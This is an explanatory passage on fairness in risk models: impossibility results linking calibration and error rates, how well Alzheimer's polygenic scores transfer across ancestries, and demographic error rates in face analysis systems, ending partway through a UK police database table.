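A model can also be wrong about a group when every input has the same effect in all groups. Suppose ε4 has an odds ratio of 3.46 in both groups, but the risk for people without it is 10% in the large group and 18% in the small one. The small group's carriers then have a risk of 43.2%, while the pooled prediction for them is 29.9%. This 13-point error is almost twice as large as the one caused by the difference in odds ratios. A gap in a model's performance between groups is therefore weak evidence that an input has a different effect in each.

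### Four ways in which groups can differ

In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) classify differences between groups by whether the inputs help cause the outcome, as a gene does, or the outcome causes the inputs, as when a disease changes a blood test or a brain scan. In each case, the groups can differ in two basic ways, and Pfohl's team worked out how the best possible predictors would behave.

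| Type of difference | What differs between groups | What is the same | Pooled predictor | Group-aware predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How common each input is | The risk for a given input | Calibrated in every group | Same predictions as the pooled one |
| Outcome shift | The risk for a given input | How common each input is | Miscalibrated in some groups | Calibrated in every group |
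| Label shift | How common the disease is | The inputs of ill people, and those of healthy people | Equal error rates, but miscalibrated | Calibrated, but error rates can differ |
| Presentation shift | The inputs of ill or healthy people | How common the disease is | Miscalibrated in some groups | Calibrated in every group |

Of the cases in the table, only label shift with a pooled predictor guarantees equal error rates. In the others, sensitivity and the false-positive rate can differ between groups even though no better predictor exists.

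*APOE* involves outcome shift, since a person's genotype is fixed before birth and the same genotype is associated with different risks in different groups. Outcome shift strictly requires carriers to be equally common in each group, and they are not, so *APOE* also involves covariate shift. Pfohl's team call this combination a complex shift. In the table, the best predictors have the same properties under complex shift as under outcome shift.

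Classifying *APOE* this way does not explain why the risks differ, because Pfohl's team do not treat group membership as a cause. In their diagrams, an unrecorded factor affects the outcome and varies between groups. The prediction error would be the same whether that factor was genetic or social, but the remedy might differ.

Pfohl's team checked their results by simulation. They generated 70,000 artificial people for each type of difference, trained models on 50,000 of them and tested the models on the rest. Adding the group as an input generally improved predictions, except under covariate shift or when the other inputs already revealed the group. But even when the predicted risks became more accurate, often either sensitivity or the false-positive rate improved while the other got worse.

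### Why the best model can have unequal error rates

To see how a perfect set of risk estimates can produce unequal error rates, suppose that ε4 has an odds ratio of 3.46 in both groups of the worked example, and that the risk without it is 10% in both. The groups now differ only in the share of carriers, which is 25% in one and 36% in the other. This is covariate shift, and the prediction of 27.8% for every carrier is exactly right. If the clinic flags everyone whose predicted risk is above 25%, it flags all carriers and nobody else:

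| | Large group | Small group |
|---|---|---|
| Share who develop the disease | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| Sensitivity | 48% | 61% |
| False-positive rate | 21% | 31% |
| Accuracy | 74% | 68% |
| Share of flagged people who develop the disease | 27.8% | 27.8% |

The small group has higher sensitivity because more of its cases are carriers, and a higher false-positive rate because more of its healthy people are too. A disaggregated evaluation would show a gap on every measure but the last, even though knowing a person's group would not improve any prediction. Pfohl's team suggest reweighting the comparison so that the groups have the same mix of inputs. This would remove these gaps, but generally not those caused by outcome shift.

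Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that such gaps are to be expected from accurate risk estimates. When groups contain different proportions of high-risk people, a single cut-off gives them different error rates. To equalize the rates, developers may have to treat some low-risk people in one group as high-risk, or some high-risk people in another as low-risk, which can harm members of both groups.

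The conflict is a mathematical one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains an identity that Chouldechova published in 2017 and that holds for any yes-or-no classifier. If *p* is the share of a group who have the disease (its base rate) and *v* is the share of flagged people who have it, then

false-positive rate = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*)/*v*] × sensitivity

Suppose two groups have different base rates but the same *v*, as in the table. If their sensitivities were also equal, their false-positive rates would have to differ, except in trivial cases such as a classifier that never produces a false positive.

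*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for risk scores. It considers three conditions: the score is calibrated in each group, ill people have the same average score in every group, and healthy people have the same average score in every group. A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the inputs allow perfect prediction. It can come close to meeting all three only if the data come close to one of these two cases.

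The core of the argument takes only a few lines. If a score is calibrated in a group, its average there equals the base rate *p*. Write *s*₁ for the average score of ill people and *s*₀ for that of healthy people. Then *p* × *s*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *s*₀ = *p*, which rearranges to

*s*₀ = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × (1 − *s*₁)

If scores are calibrated and ill people average 60% in two groups, healthy people must average 4.4% in a group with a base rate of 10%, and 10% in a group with a base rate of 20%. Both averages can match across the groups only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) uses this relation to show that the two kinds of error rise and fall together within a group when scores are calibrated. Better inputs can therefore reduce both errors, even if they cannot make the groups equal.

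Kleinberg's team assumed that a given set of inputs carries the same risk in each group, so the conflict their theorem describes would remain even if ε4 had the same effect in everyone.

The best-known dispute about this was over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS had a higher false-positive rate for Black defendants than for White defendants. The developer replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. Both statements could be true because the groups' recorded rates of reoffending differed.

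Developers have some choice over a model's error rates because they can set a different cut-off for each group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives an example in which lowering the cut-off for the group with the lower base rate raises its false-positive rate to 26.9%, the same as the other group's. But two people with the same predicted risk can then get different decisions because they belong to different groups.

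*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) proposes requiring calibration only of the scores, and equal error rates only of the yes-or-no decisions based on them. This avoids the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, but Chouldechova's identity still applies to the decisions. If base rates differ and error rates are equal, a larger share of flagged people will be ill in one group than in the other.

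Which measure matters most depends on how people use the model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that equal rates of missed cases may matter most for a screening test that only leads to a second examination. Calibration is essential for a score that a doctor reads as a probability. A dementia model might serve both purposes, so its developers would have to decide which measure mattered more before they could call a gap between groups a fault.

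### Equal error rates can hide a bad prediction

Under label shift, a model can look fair when it is not. Suppose a blood test is positive in 80% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it, in both groups. The disease affects 10% of the large group, which again makes up 90% of the population, and 30% of the small group.

Among people who test positive, 47% of the large group and 77% of the small group have the disease. A pooled model predicts 52% for both groups. If doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, sensitivity is 80% and the false-positive rate is 10% in each group, so a disaggregated evaluation of these rates would show no difference. But for people in the small group who test positive, the model understates the risk by 25 percentage points. If a harsher treatment were worthwhile only above a 70% risk, doctors who relied on the model would wrongly withhold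 that treatment from these people.

Giving the model the group label would correct the probabilities but create a gap in sensitivity. At the same 50% cut-off, doctors would treat nobody in the large group, because a positive test there means a risk of 47%. Sensitivity would be zero in that group and 80% in the small one. The gap is this large because the model has only one input with two values, but it shows that equal error rates and accurate risks can conflict.

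Calibration does not prove fairness either. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to refuse loans to minority applicants. It could base its risk scores on neighbourhood alone, ignoring income and credit history. If people of different races default equally often within each neighbourhood, the scores are calibrated for every race, but the bank turns away creditworthy people who live in poor areas. They add that a developer can do the same damage by forgetting to include an important predictor. A dementia model that gave everyone their group's average risk would be perfectly calibrated by group but would not help identify which members were likely to fall ill.

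### Data that misrepresent a group

These results all assume that the data represent the people on whom doctors will use the model. Pfohl's team also analyzed selection bias, which arises when some people are more likely than others to be included in the data. Its effect depends on what determines who is included.

The group-aware predictor remains calibrated in the full population if selection into the study depends only on the inputs or the group. For example, recruiting extra ε4 carriers or extra Black participants does not bias the estimated risk for people with a given genotype in a given group.

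If selection depends on whether people are ill, as in a case-control study, predicted risks will be wrong. If researchers recruited every ill person but only a quarter of the healthy people, a true risk of 10% would look like 31%. But if they recruit this way in every group, people with the same score from the group-aware predictor still have the same true risk, whichever group they belong to.

Even that property can fail when selection depends on both illness and group. Suppose the true risk among people without ε4 is 10% in the large group and 18% in the small one. Researchers recruit every ill person, but only a quarter of the healthy people in the large group and half of those in the small group. In their sample, 30.8% of the large group's non-carriers and 30.5% of the small group's are ill. Because these rates are almost equal, a model that treated the groups alike would appear well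 calibrated in both. Researchers could not detect the mistake from that sample alone, but they could correct for it if they knew the recruitment rates.

Errors in the outcomes used to train a model cause a similar problem. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that American police arrest Black and White people at different rates for the same minor offences, so a model that predicts arrests can overstate how often Black people offend. Likewise, if doctors misdiagnosed Alzheimer's more often in one group, a model trained on their diagnoses would learn to repeat those mistakes. An evaluation that used the same diagnoses would count the repeated mistakes as correct.

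Sometimes the outcome is missing for some patients, for example because a hospital confirms the diagnosis only for those it sends for a scan. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) develops a method for estimating a model's performance when outcomes are missing in this way and the new population also has different inputs. The method assumes that the recorded characteristics account for who has a known outcome, which would be false if doctors ordered scans partly because of something they noticed but did not write down.

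### When the group label or a better input removes the error

If the data are sound, giving the model the group label can remove the average error for each group, but only if the model can use the label in the right way. A logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, often includes ε4 and the group as separate terms. The group term can raise or lower everyone's risk in a group, but ε4 still multiplies the odds by the same number in both groups.

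Fitted to the worked example, such a model would give ε4 an odds ratio of about 3.3 in both groups. It would predict 22.7% for the small group's carriers, whose true risk is 19.5%, and 8.2% for its non-carriers, whose true risk is 10%. The error for carriers would be less than half the pooled predictor's, but the model would also be wrong about non-carriers, for whom the pooled predictor was right. The developers would need to add a term that lets ε4's effect vary by group, or fit a separate model to each group, to get all four risks right.

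Extra flexibility requires data. Liu and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, a group's calibration error shrinks only with the inverse square root of the number of people from that group in the training data. A group with a tenth as many people as another can therefore have an error about three times as large.

Pfohl's team used Californian census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The model was miscalibrated for a combined group of Native American and Pacific Islander people, who made up less than 1% of the data. Adding race and ethnicity as an input did not correct this, but fitting a separate model to each group did. The team suggest that the group's small size may explain why.

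In other cases, the label adds little because the other inputs already reveal the group. When Liu's team predicted income from 14 characteristics of 48,842 people, leaving out race or gender made the scores only slightly less well calibrated. If nearly everyone with a given set of inputs belongs to one group, that group's weight in the average is close to 1, so the pooled prediction is close to the group's true risk. A model might infer a person's ancestry this way from thousands of gene variants, but not if its only genetic input is *APOE*.

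In practice, a group label can correct a real error. Corbett-Davies and Goel examined COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, where women reoffended less often than men with similar criminal histories. Fewer than 50% of women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with the same score. Women with a score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women for this reason, and its Supreme Court has accepted this because it makes predictions more accurate.

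A racial or ethnic label is often a poor substitute for whatever changes the risk. *Ancestral origin of ApoE ε4 Alzheimer disease risk* compared 1,986 African American and Puerto Rican people who had Alzheimer's with 3,899 who were cognitively healthy. The study found that ε4's effect varied with local ancestry, with no sign that it varied with global ancestry. If that is right, the label gives only an average for people whose copies of ε4 carry different risks.

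Suppose that, in the worked example, 20% of the small group's carriers inherited ε4 on a stretch of European DNA and have the same 27.8% risk as carriers in the large group. The other 80% must then have a risk of about 17.4%, since the average is 19.5%. A model that uses the group label predicts 19.5% for all of them. It is perfectly calibrated for the group but underestimates the risk of one carrier in five by about 8 percentage points. A disaggregated evaluation by race would not reveal this hidden subgroup.

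A model that used local ancestry instead would predict both risks correctly. It would no longer need the group label if nothing else that differed between the groups affected the risk. That condition is hard to meet for dementia, because the UK Biobank analysis still found a higher rate in Black participants after adjusting for many other factors. Developers could test it by adding the group label to a model that already used local ancestry and checking whether its predictions improved.

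## Risk models tested in populations they were not built on

Polygenic risk scores are models that predict risk from gene variants, so the comparison with *APOE* applies to them literally. If a variant's link to a disease differs between two populations, a score built on one will give that variant the wrong weight in the other. Geneticists have built most Alzheimer's scores from European data. Several teams have now tested these scores, and scores built from more varied data, on people of other ancestries.

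### How a polygenic score is built

Researchers start with a genome-wide association study, which compares people who have a disease with people who don't, one genetic variant at a time. *Consensus meta-analysis of genome-wide association studies for Alzheimer’s disease and related dementias* (2026) combined 128,681 cases with 849,833 controls, all of European ancestry. Some cases were "proxy cases", typically people who reported that a parent had dementia.

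Apart from *APOE*, most common variants have small effects, with odds ratios of roughly 1.05 to 1.30 according to Angelopoulou, Stamelos and colleagues (2026), in *Polygenic Risk Scores in Alzheimer’s Disease*. The logarithm of a variant's odds ratio becomes its weight, β. Researchers multiply each weight by *G*, the number of copies that a person carries (0, 1 or 2), and add up the results:

score = β₁*G*₁ + β₂*G*₂ + β₃*G*₃ + …

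Someone with two copies of a variant whose odds ratio is 1.10 and one copy of a variant whose odds ratio is 1.20 gets a score of 0.095 + 0.095 + 0.182 ≈ 0.373. Undoing the logarithm shows that these three copies together multiply the person's odds by 1.45. The sum relies on the additive rule that Durodoye's team tested for ε4.

Researchers also choose which variants to include. Variants close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together, so dozens of them can reflect the same cause. The simplest method keeps one variant from each cluster and drops any whose statistical evidence is too weak. Bayesian methods keep hundreds of thousands of variants but shrink their weights. Because ε4 can dominate a score, many teams leave out the region around *APOE* and treat ε4 as a separate input.

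The result ranks a person against a reference group. A person at the 90th percentile has a higher score than 90% of that group, which does not mean they have a 90% chance of disease. To get a probability, developers must also account for how common the disease is at each age in the population where doctors will use the score.

### Why a score loses accuracy elsewhere

Most variants in a score probably do not affect the disease at all. They merely sit near a variant that does, and geneticists call them tags. Suppose a harmful variant multiplies the odds of a rare disease by 1.3 in everyone. The study does not measure it, but does measure a harmless neighbour. In the population studied, 90% of chromosomes with the tag also carry the harmful variant, compared with 10% of chromosomes without it. The tag will then appear to have an odds ratio of about

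(0.9 × 1.3 + 0.1 × 1) ÷ (0.1 × 1.3 + 0.9 × 1) = 1.23

In a second population with a different history, the harmful variant might be on 60% of chromosomes with the tag and 40% of those without it. The tag's odds ratio there would be 1.05. A score that used 1.23 would overstate the tag's link to disease in that population, even though the variant is equally harmful in both. For a model that uses only the tag, this is outcome shift, and measuring the harmful variant would remove the shift.

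A score's accuracy also depends on how common its variants are in a population. If a fraction *p* of gene copies carry a variant with weight β, the variant contributes about 2*p*(1 − *p*)β² to the variation in people's scores. This is 0.5β² when half of all copies carry the variant, but only 0.095β² when 5% do. Even with the right weight, a variant that is rare in a population does little to distinguish people there, so the score ranks them less well. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Three open questions in polygenic score portability*, concluded that a loss of this kind of variation was a major reason why a height score did worse in people genetically distant from those it was built on.

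Conversely, a variant may be common in the new population but too rare in Europeans for a European study to have found it. Angelopoulou's team gives the example of a variant at the gene *MPDZ* that researchers linked to Alzheimer's in a study of people with African ancestry. The team cautions that this link does not prove the variant acts only in that population, or that adding it would improve a risk score.

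Differences in variant frequency also shift a whole group's scores up or down. Xue, Blue and colleagues (2026), in *Polygenic Risk Scores for Incident Dementia in the Multi‐Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis*, found that the distribution of raw scores differed markedly between racial groups, which need not reflect differences in risk. They therefore subtracted the score expected from each person's ancestry. This makes scores easier to compare, but the adjusted scores can no longer show whether one group has a higher average risk than another.

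Finally, the harmful variant itself may have a different effect across populations, in which case better tags would not help. This may be true of *APOE*. Simple tagging cannot explain the *APOE* result, because the standard test reads the two positions that define ε4, but something near ε4 on the chromosome could still change its effect.

### How far causal effects are shared

Studying people of mixed ancestry is a good way to separate these explanations, because researchers can compare a variant's effect between copies with different local ancestry in people who may live in similar conditions.

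*Quantitative trait loci mapping of gene expression and chromatin accessibility* examined how genetic variants affected gene activity and the openness of the surrounding DNA in cells grown from 97 people from Costa Rica and Colombia. It found effects shared between European and Latin American ancestry. The sample was small, and gene activity in connective-tissue cells is very indirect evidence about dementia.

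*High Trans-ethnic Replicability of GWAS Results Implies Common Causal Variants* (Marigorta and Navarro, 2013) surveyed 28 diseases and found that odds ratios in Europeans and East Asians were strongly correlated. Replications in people of African ancestry were much less common. *Hidden structure in polygenic scores and the challenge of disentangling ancestry interactions* describes an emerging consensus that causal effects are highly correlated across ancestries, and that differences in tagging and frequency largely explain why the measured variants predict less well in some populations.

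So *APOE* looks more like an exception than a typical case. This matters for the comparison with AI because a polygenic score's poor performance in a new population is then usually weak evidence that genes act differently there. Much of the drop in performance comes from problems that more varied data can reduce. For example, *Multi-ancestry meta-analysis and fine-mapping in Alzheimer’s disease* used differences in tags between populations to narrow each of nine Alzheimer's regions to one variant with a probability above 80% of being causal.

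Individual variants could still differ between populations despite a high correlation across thousands of variants. The correlation would hardly change if one powerful variant had a different effect. Most other variants have such small effects that a study would need enormous samples to distinguish an odds ratio of 1.05 in one population from 1.10 in another.

Some traits also seem not to follow the rule. Wang's team re-estimated the effects of variants in a second group of people who were genetically close to the original sample. For the number of lymphocytes, a type of immune cell, 31.7% of the variants appeared to act in the opposite direction, compared with 9.6% for triglycerides, a type of blood fat. Some reversals would occur by chance, but the difference between the two traits is large, and the team suspect that natural selection has changed immune genes unusually quickly. Many of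 the known Alzheimer's genes are active in the brain's immune cells, so Alzheimer's may not follow the same pattern as height or blood fats.

### Alzheimer's scores in other populations

The evidence on Alzheimer's risk scores built on people of European ancestry is mixed. *Phenome-Wide Association Study of Polygenic Risk Score for Alzheimer’s Disease* tested one such score on patients in Los Angeles. Each standard deviation increase in the score was associated with 1.26 times the odds of Alzheimer's in people of European ancestry (1.13–1.40) and 1.88 times the odds in people of East Asian ancestry (1.22–2.98). The score had no detectable association with Alzheimer's in the other ancestry groups.

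Nicolas and colleagues examined the question more widely in *Transferability of European-derived Alzheimer's disease polygenic risk scores across multiancestry populations* (*Nature Genetics*, 2025). Reviewing recent evidence, Angelopoulou and colleagues conclude that European-built scores remain associated with Alzheimer's in several populations of other ancestries. They add that scores built from several ancestries can strengthen the association, particularly when they include the *APOE* region. Some of the gain may therefore come from *APOE* itself. They also warn that the often-quoted several-fold losses of accuracy come from studies of many traits and should not be assumed for Alzheimer's.

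Two teams have tested newer scores on data from the Alzheimer's Disease Sequencing Project, a large collection of genomes. Kurniansyah, Tasaki and colleagues (2025), in *A multi-ancestry polygenic risk score for Alzheimer disease*, built a score from European, African American and East Asian data and tested it on 26,874 people. Okorie (2026), in *Toward an Equitable Multidomain Framework*, compared a score built only from European data with one built from several ancestries. The table gives the odds ratio for each standard deviation of the score. Both teams left out the *APOE* region and adjusted for *APOE* genotype, age and sex.

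| Score | European ancestry | African ancestry | Hispanic or admixed American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okorie, European data only | 1.4 (1.37–1.52) | 1.08 (0.96–1.21) | 1.17 (1.10–1.24) |
| Okorie, several ancestries | 1.31 (1.24–1.38) | 1.71 (1.52–1.93) | 1.29 (1.21–1.37) |
| Kurniansyah, several ancestries | 1.52 (1.44–1.60) | 1.21 (1.11–1.32) | Caribbean 1.34 (1.22–1.46); Native American 1.14 (1.02–1.27) |

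The differences in Kurniansyah's row would matter to a patient. Suppose that people with an average score have a 10% risk in every group. Someone two standard deviations above average would have a risk of about 20% in the European group and 13% in the Native American Hispanic group. A model that used the whole sample's odds ratio of 1.39 for everybody would predict 18% for both.

The data show that Okorie's European-built score was less useful in people of African ancestry than in people of European ancestry, but they do not show that it was useless. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists build a more accurate Alzheimer's risk score using global DNA data*, therefore overstates the result in reporting that the score "completely failed" in the African group. That group included 1,847 people, of whom 470 had Alzheimer's, and the confidence interval allows an odds ratio as high as 1.21. The interval includes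 1.17, the score's odds ratio in admixed Americans.

Okorie's second row is harder to explain. Adding other ancestries raised the odds ratio in the African group from 1.08 to 1.71, well above the figure for Europeans. Kurniansyah's team, who also used data from several ancestries and tested their score on the same project's genomes, found only 1.21. If the same people are in both the data used to build a score and the data used to test it, the score looks better than it is. Okorie tried to prevent this by excluding 2,776 participants who were related to, or duplicated, people in the building data. The teams also selected and weighted variants differently. Until someone tests both scores on the same new sample, 1.71 is best treated as promising but unsettled.

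Kurniansyah's ranking of the groups is also uncertain. In separate studies, the score had an odds ratio of 1.35 both in 4,080 people of European ancestry from Framingham, Massachusetts, and in 897 African Americans. In 425 South Koreans it was 1.65, but with a wide confidence interval (1.17 to 2.34). If the score worked best in Europeans, these results would probably show some sign of it.

The team also report AUROCs of 0.77 in the European group and about 0.70 in the others. These are for the whole model, which includes age, sex and *APOE* status. A weaker effect of ε4 in some groups, or a smaller age gap between ill and healthy participants, could lower the AUROC even if the polygenic score worked equally well in every group.

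Measurements that do not depend on a doctor's diagnosis could help, but the samples are often too small. In a combined sample of 1,389 people, Kurniansyah's team found that those with higher scores had more signs of Alzheimer's in their spinal fluid. Okorie had too few such measurements to compare ancestry groups. More people had taken memory and language tests. Kurniansyah's score was associated with worse performance on these tests in the European, African American and Caribbean Hispanic groups, but not in the Native American Hispanic group, which is at least consistent with the score's low odds ratio in that group.

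### A 15-variant score

The Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis (MESA) recruited Americans without dementia and followed them, which avoids some of the problems of case-control studies. Xue and colleagues used data from 6,338 MESA participants, 560 of whom developed dementia over a median follow-up of about 17 years. They compared six scores, all of which excluded the *APOE* region.

The simplest score contained only 15 variants, taken from a European study. Each standard deviation increase in this score was associated with an 18% higher rate of dementia. A Bayesian score with 968,595 variants, which used both European and African data, did about as well, at 17%. It may have done no better partly because the African study had only 2,748 cases, compared with 21,982 in the European one.

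Xue's team then divided the participants into thirds by their share of European ancestry, which averaged 10%, 54% and 91%. The 15-variant score had the same hazard ratio, 1.27, in the lowest and highest thirds. It did worst in the middle third, where its C-index (the equivalent of AUROC for studies that follow people over time) was 0.49, no better than guessing. If accuracy simply fell as European ancestry decreased, the score should have done better in the middle third than in the lowest.

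This score and Okorie's both used the strongest variants from European studies, yet their results appear to conflict. A weak association, with a hazard ratio of perhaps 1.1 or 1.2, would be compatible with both, since the hazard ratio in MESA's Black participants was 1.27 (1.07–1.51) and this interval overlaps with Okorie's. The outcomes also differed, because MESA counted every kind of dementia and identified most cases from hospital and death records.

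None of the scores predicted dementia well, and the best C-index in the full sample was 0.54. A model with sex and ε4 status reached 0.58, and adding the best polygenic scores raised this by 0.007. When predictions are this weak, a large relative difference between groups can be small in practice.

Larger studies should improve the scores. In 2026, *Genomic analyses reveal new insights into Alzheimer's disease* analyzed 183,620 cases and 2.6 million controls from diverse ancestries and reported better polygenic prediction. According to Discover Magazine, 74,141 of the cases were proxy cases. The study found 118 risk regions by analyzing all the ancestries together and nine more by analyzing them separately. Those nine are candidates for real differences between populations, but a study can also miss a variant in one population because the variant is rare there or because few people from that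 population took part.

The same study estimated that common variants account for 19% of the variation in susceptibility to Alzheimer's, whereas twin studies attribute about 58–79% to inheritance as a whole. Even a perfect score based on common variants would leave most of the variation unexplained in every group.

### Genetic distance, age, sex and income

Labels such as "European" cover a wide range of ancestry, so some researchers measure each person's genetic distance from the people on whom a score was built. Ding and colleagues did this for 84 traits in *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum* (2023). Accuracy fell almost linearly with distance, with an average correlation of −0.95 across the traits. Even among people of European ancestry in Los Angeles, accuracy was 14% lower in the most distant tenth than in the closest tenth. The closest tenth of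 Hispanic people had about the same accuracy as the most distant tenth of Europeans, so the labels did not mark a sharp boundary in accuracy.

Wang's team reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They built scores for 15 traits using data from 336,923 UK Biobank participants, then compared the predictions with measurements of 69,500 others. Genetic distance explained very little of the variation in individual errors, about 0.5% for height.

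The two findings are compatible. Average error can rise steadily with genetic distance even if errors vary enormously among people at the same distance, because height also depends on childhood illness, diet and genes outside the score. Ding's team also measured how uncertain predictions should be in theory, while Wang's team measured their actual errors. Genetic distance can therefore predict how accurate a score will be on average in a group, but it is almost no help in deciding whether to trust the score for one patient.

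The strength of the average trend also depends on whose data the score was built on. *Insights into the Cross-Population Transferability of Polygenic Scores for Substance Use* examined scores for whether people ever start smoking. The correlation between distance and accuracy was −0.96 for a score built on European data, but only −0.33 for one built on data from people of African ancestry.

In Wang's analysis, average errors increased steadily with the Townsend index, a measure of material deprivation, for 11 of the 15 traits. For most traits, the index explained more of the variation in individual errors than genetic distance did, although neither explained much (at most 0.53% for the Townsend index). Because poverty and ancestry are often correlated, a gap in errors between ancestry groups may partly reflect living conditions.

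Comparing people within one ancestry group removes much of that overlap. Mostafavi, Harpak and colleagues (2020), in *Variable prediction accuracy of polygenic scores within an ancestry group*, found that accuracy still varied with age, sex and socioeconomic status. The accuracy of Alzheimer's scores may vary within groups too. In Framingham, Kurniansyah's score had an odds ratio of 1.42 in women and 1.15 in men, which was not statistically significant. The larger sequencing project showed no such difference, so the one in Framingham may have been due to chance. The score also had a weaker association in people with ε2 (1.16) than in people with two copies of ε4 (1.52).

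A developer who had checked only a height score would not have expected the results for other traits. For type 2 diabetes, the sensitivity of Wang's model generally increased at large genetic distances, while the share of flagged people who had the disease stayed about the same, so even the direction of a trend can depend on the measure. For asthma, the two measures followed similar trends. For white blood cell count, accuracy within groups dropped almost to zero even at short distances.

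### Models built on clinical information

Dementia models without genetic inputs can have similar problems. Researchers developed the CAIDE score in Finland to predict middle-aged people's risk of dementia from factors such as age, sex, education, blood pressure, weight and cholesterol. *Genomic‐informed dementia risk reports for equitable personalized medicine to promote brain health* (Andrews, Okorie and colleagues, 2025) tested the score on data from 20,755 Americans. Higher scores were associated with higher odds of Alzheimer's or mild cognitive impairment in Asian, Latino and White participants, but not in Black participants.

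Sample size is an unlikely explanation, because the study included about 2,300 Black participants (11% of the sample), compared with roughly 950 Latino and 580 Asian participants. A modified version of the score, based on similar information, was associated with impairment in all four groups, which suggests that how CAIDE assigned points was part of the problem. The association was still weakest in Black participants and strongest in Asian participants.

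Some clinical inputs may be proxies, like the tags in a polygenic score. Years of education, for example, stand in for things that are harder to record, such as the quality of schooling and the jobs it led to. Many older Black Americans attended segregated schools with less funding, so the same number of years could represent different things in different groups. Andrews's team did not test this explanation.

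Other clinical scores seem to carry over better. In a Texan study of Black, Mexican American and White adults, Okorie found that higher clinical risk scores were associated with cognitive impairment across the groups. Of the scores compared, CogDRisk most strongly and consistently predicted an abnormal ratio of tau to amyloid in the blood.

Andrews's team then combined clinical and genetic information in a single report that counts four warning signs: a high modified CAIDE score, a family history of dementia, ε4, and a high polygenic score. One sign raised the risk of progressing to dementia by 27%, two raised it by 83%, three doubled it, and all four increased it fivefold. The team adjusted these figures for race and ethnicity, but they still apply the same relative increase in risk to every group, and 82% of the participants were White. The team's CAIDE results suggest that the clinical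 score is a weaker predictor in Black patients. If that is true of the score or of ε4, the fivefold figure may be about right for White patients but too high for Black patients.

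## Error rates of AI systems measured by group

Unlike a dementia risk score, a program that compares faces or reads X-rays has no short list of inputs whose weights researchers can look up. To find out whether it works equally well for everyone, they need a disaggregated evaluation, which measures its errors separately for each group on cases where they already know the right answers.

### Face analysis from 2018 to 2026

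*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) measured error rates by group for three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. The study used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, grouped by skin tone. The table gives the share of faces each program misclassified.

| Program | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
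|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |

Microsoft's program failed on one face in sixteen overall but on one darker-skinned woman in five, so a buyer who saw only the overall figure would have underestimated its error rate for that group. Most of the darker-skinned people in the test were members of African parliaments, so the test could not fully separate the effect of skin tone from that of hairstyle, lighting or other differences between the sets of portraits.

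The gaps narrowed quickly. When Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing*, the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17.0% for IBM. But Amazon's program, which the first test had not covered, had an error rate of 31.4% for the same group.

Gender classifiers still show large gaps in accuracy when researchers divide people into fine enough groups. Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026), in *CIFA*, trained two standard kinds of image model to classify gender and tested them on three public collections of faces. They grouped the faces by race and age, as well as by lighting, image quality and accessories. Accuracy in the worst group was up to 26 percentage points below overall accuracy.

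Some of that gap may be due to chance, because the lowest score among many small groups tends to fall well below the model's true accuracy. If a model were 95% accurate for everyone and researchers split the test into 100 groups of 50 faces, the worst group would typically score about 86%. Aslam's team left out groups below a minimum size, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

Face recognition, unlike guessing a person's gender, involves comparing two photographs. The algorithm gives the pair a similarity score, and its operator sets a threshold above which the pair counts as a match. A false match occurs when photographs of two different people score above the threshold, and a missed match occurs when two photographs of the same person score below it.

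The standard early study of group differences in face recognition is *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on more than 18 million official photographs. False-match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100. They tended to be highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Rates of missed matches usually differed by a factor of less than three. Several algorithms from China had low false-match rates for East Asians, so the ranking of groups differed between algorithms.

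NIST still publishes such tests. Singal's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026) reports that the best-performing algorithms had changed by September 2026 but that the differences between groups remained. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software, reports that the top system in March 2025 had a false-match rate 358 times as high for women over 65 from West Africa as for men between 35 and 50 from Eastern Europe.

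That ratio compares two extremes of age, sex and region, so most pairs of groups will differ by less. It also doesn't give the error rate for either group. If the lower rate were 0.001%, the higher one would be about 0.4%. How tolerable 0.4% is depends on the algorithm's use, such as unlocking a phone or searching millions of faces for a suspect.

### The algorithm behind Britain's police database

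British police use an algorithm from Cognitec to search the Police National Database for people whose faces appear in photographs or video from a crime. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, tested the algorithm for the Home Office (the interior ministry) and published the results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025).

The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, with some police cadets. It searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women. In 3,513 searches, the database included another photograph of the volunteer. In another 3,914 it did not, so anyone the algorithm returned was the wrong person.

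When the volunteer was in the database and the laboratory set no threshold, the right person came first in 99.9% of searches. No group did noticeably worse. But without a threshold, a search for someone who is not in the database always returns a list of strangers. A threshold shortens that list, at the price of some missed matches:

| Threshold | Missed matches, everyone | False matches, everyone | White | Asian | Black |
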